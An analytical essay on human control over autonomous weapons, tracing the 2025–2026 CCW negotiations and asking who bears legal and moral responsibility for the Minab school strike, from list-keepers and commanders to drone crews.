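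One good reply is that the F-16 pilot can't spare anyone either, because he can't see who is in the compound. If control required the freedom to spare people, armed forces wouldn't control much of their ordinary bombing and shelling. A soldier close enough to show mercy may also kill a prisoner out of fear or a desire for revenge, which a machine doesn't feel. And an enemy whom the sniper spares may later shoot one of the sniper's friends.

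Opponents of autonomous weapons can accept these points and still think that something valuable is lost when machines take over killing at close range, where soldiers have been able to see the people they shoot. That seems a plausible reason to restrict certain weapons. It works less well as a definition of control, because a commander could determine exactly whom a weapon kills even if nobody was free to change their mind.

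### A warship, a barracks and a man with a phone

Suppose a commander launches a munition that recognises one class of enemy frigate and searches 1,600 square kilometres of open sea for six hours. A patrol aircraft has found no civilian ships there. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) lists warships, missiles, tanks and military radars among objects that are military by nature. The paper describes such objects as much less likely than others to have become civilian by the time of the strike.

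The commander can therefore ensure accuracy and make most of the legal judgements before launch. But the frigate might surrender after that, or the two governments might agree to a ceasefire before the munition finds the ship. An abort link would let the commander call off the attack in either case, unless the enemy jammed it, and a shorter search would make both cases less likely. Without a link, nobody can decide after launch to spare the frigate's 180 sailors, even if the ship is already on fire and heading home.

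Suppose a ship's crew fires a cruise missile at a barracks that analysts put on a target list ten years ago, and nobody has checked the building since. People chose this building, so on the chair's account it is a specific target and not a category left to the weapon. The missile will hit within metres of the aim point. But at the 1 per cent yearly rate of change assumed earlier for such lists, there is nearly a 10 per cent chance that the building is no longer military.

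By Roorda's standard the commander shouldn't launch, because he doesn't know how accurate the intelligence is. He controls where the missile lands but has little idea whom it will kill, and in that respect he has less control than the officer hunting the frigate. A final human decision wouldn't help if the person making it relied on the same old record. A satellite picture from that morning probably would help, at least if the target were a school with children in the yard. If the picture showed soldiers, the commander could choose to strike while most of them were away.

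The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that an army borrows to move troops and then returns. The bus may stop being a lawful target within hours, so a decision to attack it goes out of date faster than a decision to attack a barracks. This is why the ICRC wants to restrict the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature.

In the last case, software marks a man as a fighter because of the phone numbers he calls, and a drone attacks whoever is carrying his phone. This marking is inaccurate because relatives, shopkeepers and doctors may call the same numbers. Even if the software marked him correctly, the drone's sensors would have to detect whether he was wounded, was trying to surrender or had left the group.

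The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which using autonomous weapons against people wouldn't create a significant risk of violations. It proposes banning autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. It also fears that police forces and criminals would use such weapons.

Deciding in advance would be more accurate on a battlefield that contains only soldiers, such as a trench line that civilians left months ago. But the soldiers in the trench may still surrender, and nobody would be free to spare them.

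Giving the drone a human operator with a camera would change this case more than the other two. The operator could see the man pick up a child or raise his hands, and could decide to let him go. But the operator probably couldn't see that the man was a doctor with patients in an armed group, so a last look before the attack wouldn't reveal the software's mistake, much as it wouldn't reveal that a barracks had been wrongly labeled.

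### What governments have agreed

Governments negotiate about these weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. Between 2024 and 2026, a group of government experts worked on the elements of a possible agreement. In 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, delegates considered whether people could exercise judgement and control indirectly, for instance before a system selects and engages a target.

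The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), the experts' draft of 18 December 2025, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It counted a weapon as autonomous even if a person has set the target's parameters. Under the draft, states should ensure that users can adequately anticipate and control the weapon's effects, including by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements. The draft set no maximum for any of these.

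It also said that people should be able to deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it should destroy or disable itself. The "or" matters for advance decisions because it would let a force launch a munition that nobody can recall, as long as it shuts itself down at the end of its mission. "And" would require every weapon to have a way for people to stop it.

In the last session, which began on 31 August 2026, delegates argued about a new sentence under which people exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the anticipated effects that the attack will comply with the law. Norway feared this would make a decision before activation sufficient in every case. Pakistan feared a state could meet the requirement by making the determination in good faith, regardless of how well it could then restrain the weapon. Israel objected to the same words because they seemed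 to require too much human determination.

The experts also changed "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". Israel welcomed the change because the old phrase might suggest that people had to keep controlling a weapon while it operated. Pakistan disliked it because "control" without "human" could include a machine controlling itself. The British delegate thought human judgment was essential, but that human mechanisms were only one part of the controls a force might need.

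The chair said in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript, that the group adopted its report on Friday 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September. Both may be right, because the chair had proposed that delegates continue past midnight while officially still meeting on 4 September. The news agency AFP reported in The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) that 128 countries had agreed to the text but that it wasn't yet public.

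According to the chair, the text requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict, and specifies how people exercise them. Human Rights Watch says that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text, which lost its references to ethics, to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Neither account mentions how long or over how large an area a weapon may search. The December wording isn't a reliable guide on this point, because delegates were still changing the passage in the final week. By then it had lost its limit on the number of engagements, and Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC were asking to restore it.

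Removing predictability is a particular problem for anyone who believes in control before launch. An officer who can't intervene later depends entirely on knowing how the weapon will behave, which is one of Roorda's five points. The idea seems to have partly survived, since the chair's summary mentions a requirement that people be able to understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

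The agreed text isn't binding, and governments read it differently. Turkey stated for the record that the text creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Russia accepts that human control matters but wants each state to choose its own forms and methods. Austria said that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute, and it called for treaty negotiations.

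By then 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules, including 70 of the convention's parties, a majority. The decision fell to the convention's Review Conference in November. A majority there favoured a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one, according to the Swiss broadcaster RTS, as cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Some delegations wouldn't accept the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop".

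Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the conference ended early on Saturday 21 November and gave the work two more years. The expert group is to develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have, including whether it should become a binding protocol. According to Anews, the UN's disarmament chief called the mandate a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The ICRC also noted that in a UN General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had called for negotiations. The convention works by consensus, so those states can't outvote the governments that object.

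## Who is responsible when approval and firing are separated

A soldier who picks out an enemy, checks that he is one and shoots him is responsible for the death in every ordinary sense. When staff decide most of an attack in advance, different people take these steps, sometimes years apart. According to the Los Angeles Times, officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry into the Minab school strike blame an accumulation of small decisions rather than a single catastrophic one.

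Responsibility can mean having a task, deserving blame for doing it badly, facing a legal penalty, or feeling that one caused a death. After a strike prepared in advance, these can fall on different people. A missile crew may feel terrible about hitting a school they had no way of knowing was there, while an official who let the records go out of date may never connect the deaths with himself.

### What each person decides and knows

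| Person | What they decide | What they can know | What they should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the rule | When others may use force, and which warnings they may override | The kinds of situation likely to arise, but no particular attack | Write rules that suit those situations, and change them when they work badly |
| List-keeper | How a record describes a place, and when to check it again | What the place looked like in the latest picture they opened | Date the record, correct it and pass on doubts |
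| Lawyer | What advice to give on whether the plan is lawful | The law, and the facts in the folder | Ask how old the facts are and who checked them |
| Approving commander | Whether the attack goes ahead, and on what conditions | The folder, the advice and any warnings | Do everything feasible to verify the target, and refuse or cancel an unlawful attack |
| Weapon programmer | Which sensor readings trigger a strike | How the weapon behaved in tests, but not where anyone will use it | Test it on civilian objects and tell users about its errors |
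| Operator | Whether to fire now, within the orders | Anything from live video to a bare set of coordinates | Hold fire and report if the attack looks unlawful |

The last column mixes legal and moral duties. Article 57 places the duty to verify targets on the commander and probably on the staff who prepare the list. It doesn't mention programmers, who may have finished their work before the war began.

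A commander who delegates a task can still be responsible for how he delegates it. In the launcher example, the duty officer has to judge whether the houses are empty, but the commander is still responsible for choosing a competent officer and for writing a condition that covers the houses but not the road. If the strike kills people queuing at a water truck, both may deserve blame, the commander for the narrow condition and the officer for ignoring a queue in plain view.

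When people hand a task to someone who hasn't accepted it, no one may end up responsible for it. If the accounts of Minab are right, some staff relied on Maven to flag old intelligence, though nobody had agreed to provide that check.

Even genuine checks get weaker when people rely on each other. Suppose three reviewers examine a target separately, and each would notice a wrong label 60 per cent of the time if they knew nobody else was checking. At that rate, all three would miss a wrong label only about 6 per cent of the time. But if each relaxes because of the other two and notices only 20 per cent of wrong labels, all three will miss one 51 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for a single reviewer working alone.

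Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to an outcome that outsiders can't identify one who deserves the blame, and sometimes there isn't one. Blaming the most senior officer gives that officer a reason to repair the whole process, but it may punish him for a remark that an analyst entered in the wrong system seven years earlier. If everybody shares the blame equally, the analyst who noticed the school is blamed as much as an officer who overrode a warning. It seems fairer to ask what each person knew, what they could have found out and what they could have done about it, but the result can still be a dozen small faults that are each out of proportion to more than 150 deaths.

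### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

We blame a drunk driver for a crash even if he was physically unable to brake in time, because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. Under what philosophers call the tracing principle, a person who can't act well now may be responsible for an earlier choice that put him in that position, if he could have foreseen the kind of harm it might cause.

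The principle suits decisions made in advance. A commander who launches a loitering munition without an abort link can't stop it from hitting a farmer's lorry 100 minutes later, but he could have chosen a shorter mission or a different weapon. The principle also covers people who deliberately keep themselves ignorant. An officer who tells analysts not to bring him their doubts can't excuse himself afterwards by saying nobody told him.

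Blaming the person who made the earlier choice works less well when they couldn't foresee the later facts. Suppose an analyst correctly records a building as a barracks, and three years later the army turns it into a school. She couldn't have known that this particular building would change, though anyone who maintains such records knows that some buildings do. If that general knowledge is enough for blame, she is to blame for every record that goes wrong, but if blame requires foreseeing the specific change, hardly anyone who decides early will be responsible for anything.

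A reasonable compromise is to ask what someone aware of the general risk should have done about it. The analyst should have dated the record and set a time for the next check. If she did, the blame passes to whoever skipped the check, or to whoever decided to leave the office without enough staff to do it. Similarly, if a programmer's tank profile also matches a harvester introduced ten years later, he couldn't have tested for that, but the officer who loaded the old profile this spring could have tried it on local farm machinery.

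Tracing also requires the earlier choice to have made a difference. At Minab, an obvious candidate for that choice is Hegseth's cuts to the civilian-harm teams, because it was foreseeable that fewer reviewers would catch fewer mistakes. But a review might still have missed the mistake at Minab. The cuts may have made the strike more likely without causing it, and people disagree about how much blame that deserves.

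In some cases, nobody is responsible for civilian deaths. A family might shelter from shelling in an abandoned tank, in a valley that patrols had found empty an hour before, and be killed when a munition strikes the tank. If everyone had taken all feasible precautions, nobody would be at fault. Critics of autonomous weapons call such cases a responsibility gap, but an artillery shell could also kill the same family without anyone being at fault. Autonomous weapons may widen the gap because more happens between the last human decision and the explosion. However, a commander who knows that he can't predict what will happen in that interval is responsible for accepting the uncertainty.

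### Legal liability for Minab

International law holds a state responsible for what its armed forces do, even if no court can convict an individual. Just Security identifies two possible violations in the strike. One is attacking a building that was in fact civilian, although the United States holds that a reasonable, good-faith belief that a target is lawful satisfies the rule. The other is failing to verify the target, which is a violation in its own right. For the later missiles, the article also asks whether anyone reassessed the target after the first impact.

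*Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that the school was on an active Iranian cruise missile base. Satellite images showed a fence between the school and the base. Even without a fence, a school inside a base remains a civilian building unless soldiers use it, though attackers may strike the military buildings around it if the expected harm to civilians isn't excessive. Iran has its own duty to keep civilians away from military sites where feasible, but neglecting that duty wouldn't release the United States from its duty to check.

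Convicting an individual of a war crime is much harder. Just Security considers the Rome Statute's offence of intentionally directing an attack at a civilian object. The United States isn't a party to the statute, which established the International Criminal Court, but accepts much of its substance as customary law. The staff clearly intended to hit the building, but a prosecutor would also have to prove that someone knew it was civilian. Just Security concludes that a mistake caused by old database entries falls well short of that. The American war crimes statute, which covers civilians as well as soldiers, also requires intent and excludes collateral damage.

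In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), legal researcher Marta Bo is more willing to infer a guilty state of mind. She agrees that failing to take precautions isn't in itself a war crime, but argues that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. In her view, the failure at Minab was so apparent that it would be hard to deny that targeting staff intended an unlawful attack or consciously accepted the risk of one.

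Bo is right that prosecutors usually have to infer what someone was thinking from what he did. The inference to intent is weak here, though, because the painted walls made the school obvious only to someone who had looked at a recent picture. Her argument is stronger for recklessness, which requires only that someone knew of a serious risk and went ahead.

The UN fact-finding mission took that route in September, when it found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the crime of "launching indiscriminate attacks resulting in the loss of life or injury to civilians", according to the Hindustan Times' *US strike on Minab school, anti-govt protest crackdown*. Firing precise missiles at one building can presumably count as an indiscriminate attack because people who fire without caring whether a building is military haven't directed their attack at a military objective.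 The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* quotes the mission as saying that the United States acted "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object".

The mission and Just Security therefore disagree partly about the law. Just Security reads the Rome Statute as requiring more than recklessness, whereas the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for some unlawful attacks on civilians. President Trump said in June that nobody had purposefully attacked the school. If true, that rebuts a charge of intentional attack but not one of recklessness. The mission's standard of "reasonable grounds" is also much lower than the proof a criminal court would need.

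The mission said the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, which doesn't fit easily with the other reports. If that is right, somebody received a recent tip and failed to verify it, and the blame would shift from those who maintained the old record towards those who handled the tip. The old record and the tip could also both have contributed, if the tip made a site already on the list seem more urgent.

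Command responsibility makes commanders liable for crimes by their subordinates that they failed to prevent or punish. Just Security doubts that it applies without evidence that commanders were specifically warned of the wrong classification. It describes the test as knowing of the violation or consciously disregarding information that clearly indicated it. But under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, that test applies to civilian superiors. A military commander can be liable if he "should have known", which is easier to prove. The larger obstacle is that a subordinate must have committed a crime, which is not the case if everyone below the commander made an honest mistake. If the commander approved the strike himself, a prosecutor would more naturally charge him for his own decision.

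According to Just Security, the most realistic charge is dereliction of duty, under Article 92 of the US military's criminal code. A prosecutor would have to prove that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it, but wouldn't have to prove an intent to hit a school. Article 92 applies only to people in uniform, so it wouldn't cover a civilian analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, a Palantir engineer or the Defense Secretary.

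### What the bypassed warnings would change

Just Security's article and Bo's, published in March, both predate the July 2026 reports that commanders had ignored warnings about old records. Two CNN sources claimed that the decision to ignore the warnings directly contributed to the strike, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Aydogan's *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (2026) quotes another source as saying of the intelligence, "It was obviously old info". Nobody has confirmed these claims publicly.

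| Kind of liability | What someone must show | What the warnings would add, if confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| State responsibility for failed precautions | US forces didn't do everything feasible to verify the target | Staff knew which records needed a new check |
| War crime requiring knowledge | Someone knew the building was civilian | Little, unless a warning mentioned the school |
| War crime based on recklessness | Someone knew of a substantial risk and went ahead | Direct evidence that someone knew of a risk |
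| Command responsibility | A subordinate committed a crime that the commander should have known about and failed to prevent or punish | A reason for commanders to ask questions, but not proof of a subordinate's crime |
| Dereliction of duty | A service member neglected a duty he knew or should have known about | A particular decision, made by officers whom investigators could identify |

The reports would considerably strengthen Bo's and the UN mission's arguments. But the warnings apparently concerned the age of the records, not what had become of the buildings, so Just Security could still say that no commander had been warned of the actual mistake.

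How reckless an officer appears also depends on whether investigators look at one approval or all of them. An officer who approved 100 ten-year-old entries without new checks could honestly believe that each flagged site was probably military. But at the invented rate of change used earlier, he should have expected nine or ten to be wrong, and the chance that all 100 were still military would be less than one in 10,000. Criminal law usually examines attacks one at a time, which makes the decision to approve the whole list look less reckless than it was.

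If procedure allowed a senior officer to approve a flagged record without a new picture, the officers could argue in their defence that they did what the rules permitted. A court could still find it negligent to use that permission so freely. Whoever wrote a rule that let officers dismiss a warning without checking anything would also deserve some of the blame, as would whoever demanded so many targets in so little time.

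### Feeling responsible

Other people often choose a drone crew's targets, but the crew watches them die. The pilot releases the missile, and a sensor operator keeps a laser on the target until it hits. Enemark's *Drones, Risk, and Moral Injury* discusses the moral injury this may cause, meaning the damage people suffer when they judge that they have betrayed a deep belief about how a good person should behave. Crew members can suffer it even when lawyers have approved the strike.

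The medical evidence he cites is fairly reassuring. One American study, covering 2003 to 2011, found that drone operators had psychological problems at about the same rate as aircrew deployed to Iraq or Afghanistan. Another, of 1,084 Air Force drone operators, found that 4.3 per cent had symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with 10 to 18 per cent of troops returning from deployment. But neither study measured moral injury, and an operator with no diagnosis may still believe that he did something unforgivable.

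Evidence of moral injury comes mostly from a few people who have spoken publicly. Brandon Bryant, a sensor operator from 2007 to 2011, described "a spiritual and mental price" for doing his job as well as he could. Scott Swanson, who fired a missile from a drone over Afghanistan in October 2001, wrote 13 years later that he still remembered the body thrown into the air. These accounts show that killing through a screen doesn't always feel like a video game. They can't show how common such reactions are, since people who feel nothing have less reason to give interviews. Enemark says he wants to highlight the risk, not measure it.

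He suggests that crews may be vulnerable because they face no physical danger, go home to their families after each shift, and see the target as a person through the camera. An infantryman can justify a killing by telling himself that the other man was trying to kill him, but a drone pilot in Nevada has a similar justification only if he was protecting troops on the ground.

None of this shows whether approval in advance makes killing feel less like one's own act. To find out, researchers could compare crews who struck targets others had approved with crews who decided for themselves, and ask both about guilt as well as sleep and anxiety. They would have to account for differences between the strikes, because crews who decide for themselves are more likely to be protecting friendly troops under fire.

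Such a study would not settle who is to blame, whatever it found. A lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own usually feels something that his passenger doesn't, and we would think less of him if he felt nothing. Philosophers call this agent-regret, and a completely innocent person can feel it. The sailors who launched the missiles at Minab may feel it for the rest of their lives. Feeling untroubled also doesn't reduce the responsibility of an officer who approves 100 old records in an afternoon.

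There is a humane case for armed forces to relieve the person at the trigger of deciding whether an attack is justified. A 22-year-old sensor operator shouldn't have to decide at two in the morning whether destroying a bridge is worth the lives of people living beside it. A rested commander with lawyers and intelligence is better placed to decide, and it seems unfair to make the junior person do the killing and also wonder whether it was right. But Enemark notes that assurances from others may not remove guilt, so an approved plan may protect the operator less than it is meant to.

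Feeling less responsible may also remove a last restraint. Someone who expects to feel responsible for a death has a strong reason to look again, ask an awkward question or refuse. If he thinks he is only carrying out a decision, he may assume that other people have already dealt with whatever is bothering him. The camera operator over the Kunduz hospital voiced his doubt anyway, but a crew that felt more responsible might have pursued it.

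Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different parts of the decision. A missile crew who receive only coordinates can't tell that there is a school at the target, so little is lost by relieving them of responsibility, provided that someone who can see the site takes it on. A drone crew can see who is standing beside the target. Their commander can decide for them whether missile launchers are worth attacking, but the crew should remain fully responsible for reporting what they see and for holding fire when it doesn't match the plan.

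### Names, dates and reviews

Armed forces could require every approval to include a name, a date and the supporting evidence. A commander learns almost nothing from an entry marked "validated". If the entry recorded that a particular analyst had compared the building with a picture taken on 3 February and seen no sign of civilian use, the commander would know what the analyst had checked, and the analyst would have a reason to look carefully before signing. The record should also name whoever accepted each task, so that staff don't assume a contractor's software is doing a check that its maker never promised.

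Bo recommends better logging of decisions, and mentions tamper-resistant records based on blockchain technology. These would stop someone from changing an entry after a disaster, but not from signing for a check he hadn't made. Recording the time of each approval as well as the name would help, because a reader could then work out that an officer who approved 300 targets in an hour spent an average of 12 seconds on each.

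Recording who approved each target can also be unfair. The log would show that an officer spent 12 seconds on an approval, but not that a superior had ordered 300 targets by evening, unless staff recorded that order too. If an analyst writes down a concern and investigators later punish them for not pursuing it further, the next analyst may write nothing. Punishment makes most sense for people who had a clear warning and enough time to act, and much less for someone who left an honest note in a badly designed system.

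A review should therefore examine the decisions of the people who wrote the rules and set the pace. In the Minab case, it would have to establish who decided to check fixed sites last, who let officers override warnings and who kept the civilian-harm team out of the planning. Much depends on the kind of inquiry the government orders. After an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers in Kuwait on 1 March, an Army investigation recommended no disciplinary action. But an official said it had examined the circumstances of the attack without trying to determine whether anyone was guilty of wrongdoing, according to the International Business Times UK's *Army Inquiry Recommends No Disciplinary Action Over US Soldiers' Deaths in Kuwait*. Witnesses may speak more openly to an inquiry that doesn't assign blame, but a separate inquiry then has to determine whether anyone did wrong.

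Cooper appointed an Air Force general from outside his command to investigate the Minab strike, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). That gives the investigator some independence, but the findings went back to Central Command, which carried out the strike and whose own procedures are in question. The senators who wrote to the Pentagon in July asked for an unclassified version and a list of specific corrective actions, which would let outsiders judge whether the remedies fit the failures.

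Publishing the report matters most for holding to account the people whom military law can't reach. A court-martial could try an officer who ignored a warning, but not a Defense Secretary who cut the review teams or a president who demanded an overwhelming assault. Congress and the voters are the main check on those decisions, and Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the election. Mark Esper, who was Defense Secretary in Trump's first term, told reporters for a story that appeared in The Straits Times that the military should acknowledge its mistakes and make sure they don't happen again.
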